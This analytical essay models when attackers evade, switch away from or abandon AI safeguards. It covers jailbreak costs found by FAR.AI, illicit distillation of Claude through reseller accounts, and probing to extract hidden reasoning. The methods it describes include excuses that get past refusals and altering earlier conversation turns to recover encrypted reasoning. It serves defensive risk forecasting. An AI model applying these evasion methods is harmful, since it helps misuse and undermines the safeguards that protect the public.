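An attacker who wants help with chemical weapons can expect to spend at least $14,200 on a jailbreak for Fable 5 or about $102 on one for Grok 4.5, if he searches as FAR.AI did. The best-protected models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much as Grok in the four subjects where Grok had universal jailbreaks, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. If other costs are equal, evading the stronger filter makes sense only when

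**N·s·(g₁ − g₂) > F₁ − F₂**

Here g₁ and F₁ are the payoff and fixed cost for the better-protected model, and g₂ and F₂ are those for the other model. For chemistry, the right-hand side is at least $14,098. An attacker who expects 1,000 useful answers would need each to be worth about $14 more from the better-protected model. An attacker who expects only 20 would need each to be worth about $705 more. Most attackers would do better to switch models, as the platform for life scientists did and the Chinese AI company Zhipu did when it abandoned a filtered model.

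The richest attackers may decide otherwise. For a criminal group demanding $1.5 million, a method that cost $14,200 would pay for itself if the better model raised the chance of payment by one percentage point. Such a group could also afford to hire a specialist.

In biology, FAR.AI's random search found no easy alternative among the four models, but the platform for life scientists found a more permissive model for requests that Claude refused. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tested requests with few plausible legitimate uses, while a grant application looks like ordinary science. A competitor can have a strong filter against obvious weapons work and still allow much of what Anthropic blocks.

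Companies can reduce these differences if they choose to. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biology jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, although it did no better in most other subjects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's view that robustness usually depends on how much effort and money a company puts into its defences. Better filters at the least protected company would remove the easiest alternative for all attackers, while further improvements at the most protected company would mostly affect those who had a reason not to switch to a competitor's model.

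### Does a less protected model give less help?

Companies with strong filters can reply that an attacker who switches ends up with a worse model. The avian influenza case supports this reply, if Anthropic is right that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. An attacker who switches may still do harm, but more slowly or with more mistakes.

The reply is weaker when the alternative is another company's leading model. Davies found that a model's general ability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so an attacker may be able to find a less protected model that is nearly as capable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were their companies' flagship models when FAR.AI tested them.

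Attackers can also switch to open-weight models, which Davies described as 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. For hacking, then, a perfect filter on the best closed model would delay a patient attacker by about half a year. During that time, defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, if the filter doesn't block them.

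Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks takes this into account. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. Such a jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would rate zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A filter also loses value as other models become able to provide what it blocks, even if nobody ever gets past the filter.

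## AI companies that copy a rival's model despite bans

Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs. It is usually legitimate, as when a company makes a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. Illicit distillation means gathering the outputs of another company's model covertly, on a large scale and without permission. The companies Anthropic accuses of it have far more money and skill than the petty criminals in Talos's logs, so they could afford expensive evasion if they needed it.

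Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the company does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese company that wants to copy Claude therefore has to get around first this ban and then the safeguards against copying.

### What a rival's answers are worth

To train a model, a company needs huge numbers of problems with good solutions. It can pay experts to write the solutions, or let its own model keep trying until some attempts succeed. Getting solutions from a stronger model is much faster. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four uses for a rival's model: writing training examples, revealing its reasoning, cleaning up other data and grading the new model's answers. The reasoning, which a model writes out before it answers, is valuable because it shows how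 to reach the answer, so many American companies hide it.

The rival model's answers cost little compared with the rest of the work. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the first three campaigns Anthropic reported, which made 16 million exchanges with Claude, produced 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At an assumed average of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $1.5 million to $4 million at the official price. CNAS estimates that a large training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

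Nobody outside these companies knows how much copying improved their models. Measuring this would require the company's own data and training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Chinese models come closest to American ones in subjects such as programming. Distillation could explain this, but so could a decision to work on the most profitable subjects first.

CNAS argues that these companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. Their persistence doesn't show that the improvement was large, though, because at these prices even a small one would be worth buying. CNAS also writes that the copied text, divided among the three companies, exceeded by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for one stage of training its R1 model. An equal division would make each share about 8 to 21 times that amount, but the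 real division was very unequal. DeepSeek made less than 1 percent of the exchanges and, by Lambert's method, got roughly 1 billion to 4 billion tokens, which is less than it used for that stage of R1's training.

### Claude at a tenth of the price

Customers in China usually reach Claude through a proxy reseller, a business that sends their requests through accounts it controls. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* found that few businesses run the whole operation. Some register accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or payment cards, and the reseller sells access to the public. Account merchants in the 2010s relied on similar suppliers. When Anthropic began asking some users for photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026, the trade already had ways to pass such checks by faking documents or recruiting real people in poorer countries.

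Qian reports that resellers usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and that their prices are 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 resellers and found median discounts of 94 to 98 percent at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. A customer who evades the country ban therefore pays less than someone who buys from Anthropic legally.

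Resellers can charge so little partly because they keep their own costs down by collecting free trial credits, buying other people's unused allowances and dividing flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. Some accounts are paid for with stolen payment cards, but Qian could not establish what share.

Some resellers also cheat. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 resellers and found that many substituted other models for the ones they advertised. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, while the real model scored 84 percent. The true discount is therefore smaller than the price lists suggest. Substitution would hurt an AI company more than an ordinary programmer, because the company would unknowingly train its model on a weaker one's answers.

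A reseller can also save its customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from these sales, though she could not verify that resellers do this systematically. Anthropic later reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought such transcripts from data vendors, which makes the developers' account more believable. According to Anthropic, another company, MiniMax, secretly ran a reseller that offered only American models. If so, MiniMax's customers paid for the access while MiniMax collected the answers, so its cost per use (c) could have been negative.

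The resale trade is large and fairly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other American models. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 resellers and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly dollar-pegged stablecoins. The rest evidently use ordinary payment services such as WeChat and Alipay. Unlike pharmacies advertised by spam, these resellers can be paid through companies that American card networks do not control.

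Most of the resellers' customers are not AI companies. Qian describes customers who are professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and criticises both Anthropic and the White House for writing as if Chinese AI companies had set up the resellers to copy models. The resellers would stay in business even if every AI company stopped copying Claude, though they would lose some income from transcripts.

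### Bans from February to September

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax made over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Chainalysis has since found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after American model launches, though it cannot confirm why. Both findings suggest that customers value the newest model most and keep ways to evade the bans ready for it.

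Anthropic was already banning accounts, but resellers replaced each one it closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying with ordinary customers' requests, which made the copying harder to recognise. In its February disclosure, Anthropic said it had built tools to detect such campaigns, was sharing information with other companies and had tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up programmes that fraudsters exploited most.

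The copying continued on a larger scale. In a June letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of making 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). On April 23, a day after the exchanges began, the White House had promised action against such campaigns.

In September Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them.

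| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had counted in the whole campaign it disclosed in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but there is no sign that publicity and bans discouraged the company.

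Alibaba's two totals can both be right if its campaign sped up sharply, from about 640,000 exchanges a day in the spring to more than 2 million a day after June 5. This is possible, since Anthropic recorded a peak of nearly 3 million. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to the second. A company that keeps a spare pool expects bans and has budgeted for them.

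This case therefore supports the third part of the rule, that abuse recovers within about four months when a defence destroys only what attackers can easily replace. Qian estimates that the trade can set up a replacement within hours.

Some companies had a further reason to accept the cost of evading the bans. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. It could use the same answer to serve a customer and to train its own models.

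### Twelve thousand attempts to get at the reasoning

Claude's hidden reasoning took more work to obtain. One company, which Anthropic does not identify, sent over twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal this reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The company then ran a much larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

This is essentially the search for jailbreaks that FAR.AI's testers ran, except that a real attacker ran it and then used the results. If the requests were as long as Lambert's figures imply, twelve thousand of them would cost about $1,100 to $3,000 at the assumed official price. Engineers' time would add to this fixed cost (F), but for a company planning millions of exchanges, the fixed cost per exchange would be negligible.

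The fourth part of the rule predicts that a company will switch to an equally good, less protected model, but this one looked for a way past Claude's protections instead. That may not contradict the rule, because other American companies also hide their models' reasoning, and this company may have thought Claude's reasoning was worth the effort. We cannot count the case for or against the rule without knowing what else the company tried.

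### Why Zhipu gave up on Fable

Zhipu's choice is easier to interpret because Anthropic observed both the switch and the reason for it. Zhipu wanted the GLM 5.3 model it was preparing to be better at hacking, so its researchers turned public data on software flaws into practice problems and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfered, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable.

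Zhipu then collected the solutions from another American company's leading model and used an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, mainly to grade them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

Zhipu was able and willing to invest in evasion, having already run a separate campaign to collect Claude's reasoning through 273 fraudulent accounts. It switched to another model only when evasion became hard and that model offered something similar, as the fourth part of the rule predicts. The Spanish-speaking attacker in Talos's logs made the same choice with far fewer resources.

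The switch made less difference to the public than to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) still cites Zhipu as an example of a company that distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. Fable's safeguards may have left Zhipu with worse training data, but nobody has published a comparison.

### Making each account less useful

Bans mostly failed because they added so little to the attacker's cost per exchange. At its peak, Alibaba got about 850 exchanges a day from each account. Suppose a replacement account cost $30, roughly the top price Qian gives for a real person's iris scan in an earlier black market for verified identities. If Anthropic closed each account after ten days, replacements would add about a third of a cent to the cost of each exchange. The text of each exchange would cost 1 to 2.5 cents, assuming a reseller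 charges a tenth of the official price.

If each account lasted only one day before being banned, replacing accounts would add three and a half cents per exchange, more than the text itself costs. Bans can therefore work against large-scale copying only if the company detects the accounts very quickly or makes them much more expensive to obtain.

Anthropic also tried to limit what rivals could extract from each account. Claude now summarises its reasoning, so a stolen transcript is less useful for training. The full reasoning is encrypted, but attackers had learned to recover it by altering the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that rejects such alterations. Anthropic introduced this check with Fable 5.1 for customers' software accounts created on or after August 31, 2026.

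In October Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had made the number of reasoning tokens extracted "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", a reduction of around 90 to 99 percent (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

These measures reduce the payoff (g) or the success rate (s) on every account they cover. A new account does not help, because it has the same restriction. If an attacker gets only a tenth as much reasoning from each exchange, the same amount of reasoning costs ten times as much, and buying accounts at a 90 percent discount only brings the cost back to what it was at the official price before the change.

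On some newer models, Claude can reread a piece of reasoning only for the account that produced it or a linked account. Anthropic points out that this makes harvested transcripts harder to use after it bans the account. Attackers used to lose only an account they could replace in hours, but a ban can now also make some of the material they collected through it useless. This raises the loss on detection (L), much as it rose for pharmacies whose banks kept part of their money.

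### How much the October figure can show

The October announcement came only six weeks after the check began to apply to new accounts. Twitter's mass suspension of fake accounts also looked very effective on the first day, but merchants had partly recovered two weeks later. The company that tried twelve thousand techniques could try many more, and Anthropic's evidence is too early to show whether they would fail.

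The total harvested may also fall because attackers are getting less from each attempt, which would benefit everyone. Or they may be making fewer attempts because they have moved to another company's model, which would mainly benefit Anthropic, as in Zhipu's case. Telling these apart would require the number of attempts as well as the amount harvested, and ideally the same figures from OpenAI and Google.

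Anthropic can count only the copying it recognises. If the attackers who remain are better at looking like ordinary customers, the measured fall in copying will be larger than the real one. Companies that buy transcripts from resellers are especially hard to count, because the requests behind those transcripts come from ordinary customers.

The measures also prevent some uses of Claude better than others. Hiding the reasoning does little to stop a company from training on Claude's final answers, or from using Claude to clean data and grade another model's work. Zhipu used Claude for both cleaning and grading. A company that can no longer get the reasoning may decide that these other uses are still worth paying a reseller for.

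Another gap is that on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check on altered conversations does not apply to accounts created before August 31. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, but any resellers that had stocked up beforehand would now hold exempt accounts in limited supply. Merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts often held them for months. If resellers now charge more for older accounts, that would be good evidence that the check works on newer ones. Anthropic has since closed the gap on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, where the check covers every API account, meaning any account that a customer's software uses to access the model.

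The change also burdens honest developers. Programs that shorten a long conversation or change the available tools partway through now produce an error unless the developer rewrites them. The developer can instead discard the affected reasoning, but Claude may then use many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic offers new features that replace the most common of these edits and says that people who use its own apps don't need to change anything. An attacker with engineers already working full time on extraction may adapt more easily than a small software company.

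### Disputed evidence and weak penalties

Almost everything known about particular companies' campaigns comes from Anthropic, which competes with them and supports American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Critics of those restrictions argue that the rapid progress of Chinese AI companies is evidence that the restrictions don't work. Anthropic replies that this progress depends "in significant part" on copied abilities, so reports of large distillation campaigns help its argument. However, a company that wanted only to look good would be unlikely to publicize that a rival had made 151 million exchanges with its model.

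Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details of requests and information from other companies. In February it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check these claims because the records are private. Shared resellers make attribution harder. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts that Alibaba was using. It is much easier to establish that someone at a company took part than to determine how many of the exchanges were that company's or whether its managers approved them.

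Anthropic's account has some corroboration. According to CNAS, OpenAI has also named Chinese companies and described a "maturing ecosystem" that adapts to its defences. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning but did not name anyone. Both companies share Anthropic's commercial interest, so neither is neutral. Still, three competing companies have reported similar behaviour, and Qian and Lenhard found the resellers advertising in public.

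People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. It is a standard method, and the copied model's owner still has the original. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks a trade secret claim would be very unlikely to succeed under current American law. Distillation often breaks the terms of service, but LawAI objects that if every such breach counted as "theft", the word would have no clear limit. It considers false identities and evasion of access controls the more serious legal question. On that view, Alibaba's alleged use of fake accounts matters more legally than what it did with the answers.

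Anthropic objects to other companies distilling Claude partly for safety reasons. Its safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model, and it has found in its research that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities even when the copied text contains little about biology or hacking. A company could add its own safeguards, but Anthropic says that in practice distilled models have had weaker ones.

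DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi allegedly sent their customers' conversations to Claude. Those conversations included names, company data and working passwords. In one, a Chinese technology company was analysing plans for its main AI programme, apparently unaware that the plans were being sent to an American competitor's model.

Companies that copy a rival's model have so far faced little risk of punishment. Alibaba trades on the New York Stock Exchange and does business in the United States, so it has more to lose than a Beijing reseller. Anthropic asked lawmakers to penalise companies that copy its models, and a House committee had already approved a bill in April to identify and punish them. Uren thinks action against named companies is more promising than breaking up the resellers, but he doubts that the American government will risk a wider trade dispute. In June it was about to put more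 than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but it held back to avoid raising tensions with China.

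## Forecasting evasion of AI safeguards

The table compares the five parts of the rule with what happened in the three AI cases.

| Part of the rule | What happened with AI models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers evade while it pays and stop within months once it does not | Most criminals in the exposed chat logs got past refusals with an excuse. Zhipu gave up on Fable when its safeguards got in the way | Fits, but nobody recorded what attackers earned |
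| Blocking one method at a time drives away few customers of rented evasion | Resellers stayed open through months of bans, but stolen access more than doubled in price | Undecided |
| Abuse recovers within about four months if a defence destroys only cheap things | Copying of Claude grew after the February bans, and the life scientists' platform returned within days | Fits |
| Attackers switch to an unprotected target that pays as well | A Spanish-speaking hacker, the platform and Zhipu all switched | Mostly fits |
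| Repeated police action achieves less than the first | Police took no comparable action | Not tested |

The prediction of a quick recovery was the most accurate. The companies copying Claude lost little more than accounts to Anthropic's bans. By early June, Alibaba alone had made more exchanges with Claude than the three companies accused in February had made together.

The prediction that attackers will switch when an alternative "pays as well" held in the three clearest instances, but that phrase is too vague. Whenever an attacker builds a bypass instead, someone defending the prediction can say that no alternative was quite as good. One company tried twelve thousand ways of getting at Claude's reasoning, and nobody outside the company knows what alternatives it considered. A forecaster therefore has to name the alternative and say how good it is before the attacker chooses.

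The rule also missed an outcome. It covers attackers who evade, switch or quit, but the avian influenza researcher carried on with weaker versions of Claude. This will be common wherever a filter sends blocked requests to a weaker model. The forecasts below count moving to a weaker model as switching, even when the same company provides both models. Each forecast covers one safeguard, because an actor can evade one while switching away from another, as the life scientists' platform did with a country ban and a filter.

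The score probably flatters the rule, because companies report mainly on people who kept going.

### Turning red-team hours into risk

Existing quantitative models of AI misuse differ in how they represent the attacker's effort. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start with a red team, a group that a developer pays to attack its own safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the red team tries to get the AI model to answer them. The developer records how many hours each member takes to get a given number of answers.

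Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer measures them separately. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time a second team needed to get a new account.

The next step is to work out how much the lost time matters. The model covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only attempts that take more than two weeks. It assumes that

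**P₁(r/Q + E(r)) = P₀(r/Q)**

- r: the number of harmful requests the model has answered
- Q: the number of such requests a novice makes per day when nothing blocks them
- E(r): the time spent evading safeguards to get r answers
- P₀ and P₁: the chance of success after a given time, without and with safeguards

A novice who gets the same answers despite the safeguards is just as likely to succeed but takes longer. In a hypothetical case, a novice would need 100 days and 300 answers from an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards takes two hours per answer. At eight hours a day, that adds 75 days. If 30 percent of novices would persist for 100 days but only 10 percent for 175, the safeguards stop two thirds of those who would otherwise have persisted long enough. A universal jailbreak that takes ten days to find would reduce the delay from 75 days to ten and remove most of the protection.

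The developer then averages the chance of success over the time novices are willing to spend, and multiplies the result by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model gives the risk the model adds.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit because novices still need time to use what they learn. A developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict the model within a month would act in time. This result depends on inputs they invented, and they warn that the method suits only harms that take many requests over days or weeks.

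Measuring effort in time makes sense for someone who expects no income. This measure could fail if novices can buy a bypass, as spammers bought CAPTCHA answers, but the red team in this scheme may also buy from black markets. The developer buys jailbreaks there too when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

The model handles alternatives to the assistant less well. It assumes that novices keep making the same requests to the same assistant, however long evasion takes. This is acceptable for a company estimating only the harm its own assistant adds, since someone who leaves no longer gets help from it. But the assumption is of little use for estimating total harm, which also depends on where that person goes. The model also fixes the number of attempts per year, although a widely known jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Clymer and colleagues accept that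 some of their assumptions are false, and recommend choosing values that overstate the risk.

### Models that leave evasion out

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage, and how these would change if attackers used an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Nine security experts supplied the estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and language models playing experts supplied the rest.

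The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increase. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the models they tested are now far out of date.

All nine scenarios assume that the attacker already has full use of the AI system. Murray and colleagues suggest correcting for safeguards by multiplying by the probability that an attacker can get access. This would overstate what a safeguard achieves, because many attackers who cannot get past it will use something else. A better correction weights three outcomes:

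**expected damage = e·D₁ + w·D₂ + x·D₀**

Here e, w and x are the probabilities that an attacker evades the safeguard, switches to another model or gives up on AI, and D₁, D₂ and D₀ are the damage in each case. Suppose attackers cause damage of 200 with the protected model, 180 with the next best one and 100 without AI. If a fifth of them evade the safeguard, simple multiplication gives 120, because it assumes the rest give up on AI. But if 70 percent switch and only 10 percent give up, the damage is 176, so the safeguard prevents 24 rather than 80.

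*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) comes closer because it proposes a network of linked probabilities in which attackers' access to powerful models is one input. That input still needs an estimate, which a forecast of evasion could supply.

### When an attacker stops searching

In October 2026 Majumdar and Chavan published a model in which the attacker decides how hard to look for a weakness. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat security as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other sees the move and responds. The defender first pays for two things, finding weaknesses before attackers do and repairing them once attackers have got in. The attacker then chooses how much to spend on searching. The best choice is to spend nothing when

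**m·μ ≥ v·r/k**

- m: the rate at which the defender finds a weakness first
- μ: the rate at which the defender repairs a weakness that an attacker is using
- v: what the attacker gains per day of using it
- r: how fast one unit of search effort finds it
- k: what a unit of effort costs

Suppose a working bypass earns $1,000 a day, and one unit of search costs $500 and would find a bypass in 50 days on average. The right-hand side is 0.04, so the attacker gives up if the defender's average discovery time multiplied by its average repair time, both in days, is 25 or less. A defender that takes ten days on average to find a weakness would have to repair it within an average of two and a half days.

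If repair also takes ten days, the attacker spends $2,500 on five units of search. He has an even chance of finding the weakness first, so he can expect $5,000 worth of use and a profit of $2,500.

A better defence can make the attacker work harder. If the same defender had needed 20 days to find weaknesses, the attacker would have bought only about 4.6 units and succeeded 65 percent of the time. Someone who saw attempts increase after the defence improved might wrongly conclude that the improvement had failed.

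The model leaves out two important terms of the decision formula, the loss on detection and the best alternative. An attacker who could make $3,000 with a less protected AI model would not start a search worth $2,500, even though the defender is far from the threshold. The model therefore overstates how fast a defender has to be against attackers who have alternatives. It also assumes that the attacker knows how quickly the defender works, and its numbers are illustrative rather than fitted to real attacks.

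The paper also compares blocking attacks one at a time with blocking whole families of them. In its example, there are 1,000 working attacks, and the defender happens to find one in each round of testing. If each repair blocks only the attack found, blocking all of them takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds. Both figures assume that repairs work and that later updates do not undo them. When longer conversations or new tools keep adding possible attacks, some remain unblocked at any given time.

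*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (Varshney and Wu, 2026) presents a related model of future mobile networks in which attackers can change route. In this model, better defence reduces how many kinds of attacker can profit. Once the ordinary routes are well protected, the remaining threat comes mainly from attackers who can invent new ones. Evidence from services that sell DDoS attacks suggested something similar, since the operators who survived the first police action returned faster after the second.

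### How to make a forecast

No existing model predicts whether an attacker will evade, switch or quit, but a forecaster can combine their methods with the older cases.

1. Name one kind of attacker, one safeguard and a period. "Criminals will get around AI safety measures" can never be wrong.
2. Estimate the inputs to the decision formula as ranges: the payoff of a success, the cost of building and using a bypass, how long it lasts, what the attacker loses if caught, and the value of the best alternative.
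3. Draw values from those ranges many times, and count how often evasion comes out ahead.
4. Find the closest past case and see how often attackers evaded there. If the two figures are far apart, find out why before settling on a number between them.
5. Give probabilities for evasion, switching and quitting that add up to 100 percent.
6. Write down what evidence will count as each outcome, who will judge it, and on what date.

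Forecast ranges should be widest for quantities such as numbers of attackers and sums of money, because the experts Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about these than about probabilities. Language models can produce estimates cheaply, but their estimates of such quantities were up to 70 percent lower than the experts'.

Tooling cost is easy to mismeasure because jailbreak tests usually report how many attempts succeed. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) criticises this measure because some attempts need far more computing power than others, and instead measures the computing power an attacker needs to reach a given chance of success. This can be converted into a monetary cost, but skilled labour and replacement accounts add to the total.

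A forecast's score is the sum of the squared errors for the three outcomes, where each error is the forecast probability minus 1 if the outcome happened and minus 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent evasion, 20 percent switching and 10 percent quitting scores 0.14 if the attacker evades and 1.14 if the attacker switches. Giving each outcome a probability of one third always scores 0.67, so a forecaster who does not average below 0.67 over many forecasts has learned nothing useful from the procedure.

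The three forecasts below show how it works. All of their numbers are illustrative, including the probabilities.

| Attacker and safeguard | Period | Evade | Switch | Quit | Input that moves the forecast most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk scam operator, refusals | 30 days after a refusal in January 2027 | 75% | 20% | 5% | How often an excuse works |
| Rival laboratory, misuse monitoring | January to June 2027 | 80% | 15% | 5% | The penalty for being caught |
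| Lone person seeking a mass-casualty weapon, content filter | 90 days after a block in 2027 | 2% | 58% | 40% | Whether a ready-made bypass is available |

### A scam operator who gets refusals

Suppose a scam operator wants a model to write 10,000 replies to potential victims in a month. Each usable reply saves two cents of labour and costs 0.2 cents to generate. An excuse that gets the model to comply takes $5 worth of time to think up and works nine times out of ten. The operator also has a 50% chance of losing an account that costs $6 to replace. Evasion would net $152 on average, while running an uncensored open-weight model, which writes slightly worse replies, would net $90.

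| Change | Evasion nets | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $152 | Evade |
| Certain loss of the account | $149 | Evade |
| Excuse costs five times as much | $132 | Evade |
| Replacement account costs $150 | $80 | Switch |
| Excuse works half as often | $62 | Switch |

The closest past cases are spammers facing filters and the criminals in the exposed chat logs, and most of them evaded. The calculation clearly favours evasion, but operators differ, so the forecast is a 75 percent chance of evasion rather than 100. If excuses worked half as often, a reasonable forecast might be 35 percent evasion, 55 percent switching and 10 percent quitting.

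A refused operator would count as evading safeguards if the AI company's records showed that they got help with the same scheme within 30 days, on the same account or a linked one. Those records would not show whether the other refused operators switched to something else or quit. Unless police or researchers recover the operators' own files, forecasters should score only two outcomes, evasion and everything else. The forecast also omits operators who are never refused, such as romance fraudsters whose requests look like roleplay.

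### A rival laboratory whose accounts get banned

Suppose the laboratory wants 20 million exchanges, each worth ten cents as training data. It pays two cents per exchange through resellers and $200,000 for engineers, and expects to lose $90,000 in accounts and unusable material. Copying the protected model would net $1.31 million. Copying another American company's model, whose exchanges are worth eight cents each, would net $910,000 at the same costs.

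| Change | Copying nets | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.31 million | Evade |
| Engineers cost twice as much | $1.11 million | Evade |
| Accounts last one day, not ten | About $670,000 | Switch |
| Each exchange is worth half as much | $310,000 | Switch |
| 5 percent chance of a $100 million penalty | −$3.69 million | Quit |

At least two of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February were copying Claude again by July, so the base rate for evasion is high. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) also describes frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities.

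Faster bans and less useful answers push the laboratory towards a competitor's model. Only the penalty makes the laboratory stop copying, because the penalty would apply whichever American model it copied. A law allowing such a penalty would change the forecast much less than the first time a court or ministry imposed one. After that, a reasonable forecast might be a 40 percent chance that the laboratory evades the safeguards, a 10 percent chance that it switches to a competitor's model and a 50 percent chance that it stops copying.

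The judge would record evasion if an AI company published evidence by June 30, 2027 that the laboratory had made more than a million exchanges through false accounts since January, and switching if only a different company published such evidence. If no company did, the judge would record quitting, although the laboratory might just have hidden its activity better. A careful forecaster would lower the probability of a recorded evasion to allow for undetected cases.

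### A lone person and a mass-casualty weapon

What this attacker wants has no market price, so the calculation has to use time and risk instead of money. Suppose he is willing to spend 300 hours with AI models on a plan that would take 200 without safeguards. If finding a bypass would take another 150 hours, the total of 350 exceeds his limit and he gives up. If someone else has published a bypass that he can learn in five hours, the total is only 205 and the filter no longer stops him. A working universal jailbreak that is widely available might therefore raise the forecast probability of evasion, the outcome that matters most, from 2 percent to 20 percent.

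Research on terrorists' choice of methods suggests that many actors blocked by a safeguard will switch to another model or another method of attack. In 1993 Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Lone attackers also tend to use familiar weapons, and Timm and colleagues note that they have already used AI models to plan mass shootings and bombings. Somebody who gives up on a biological weapon and buys a gun may still kill people, but probably far fewer, so a filter can be well worth having even if it prevents no attacks.

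Some actors don't choose the easiest method. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and plenty of money, spent years on biological weapons without success before it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sect seems to have been drawn partly to the particular weapon, so a forecaster who assumed it would choose the easiest way to commit mass murder would have been wrong for years.

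Successful biological attacks are too rare to provide a base rate. The essay *How to solve AI biosecurity* cites the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and injured 17. The main suspect, an experienced US Army weapons researcher, died before any trial. An expert like that needs little help from a model. If a model made novices as capable as experts, forecasters would have no record of past attacks by such people to draw on.

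Someone who expects to die in an attack may not care about prison, but being caught beforehand would stop him from carrying it out. If he believes that AI companies report requests for help with an attack to the police, he may avoid their models altogether, even if he could get past the filter.

Organised groups need a separate forecast because they have engineers and budgets. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that one group tried to use Claude for conventional weapons in Yemen and infers that it was the Houthi militia. Two similar cases were in Russia and three in China.

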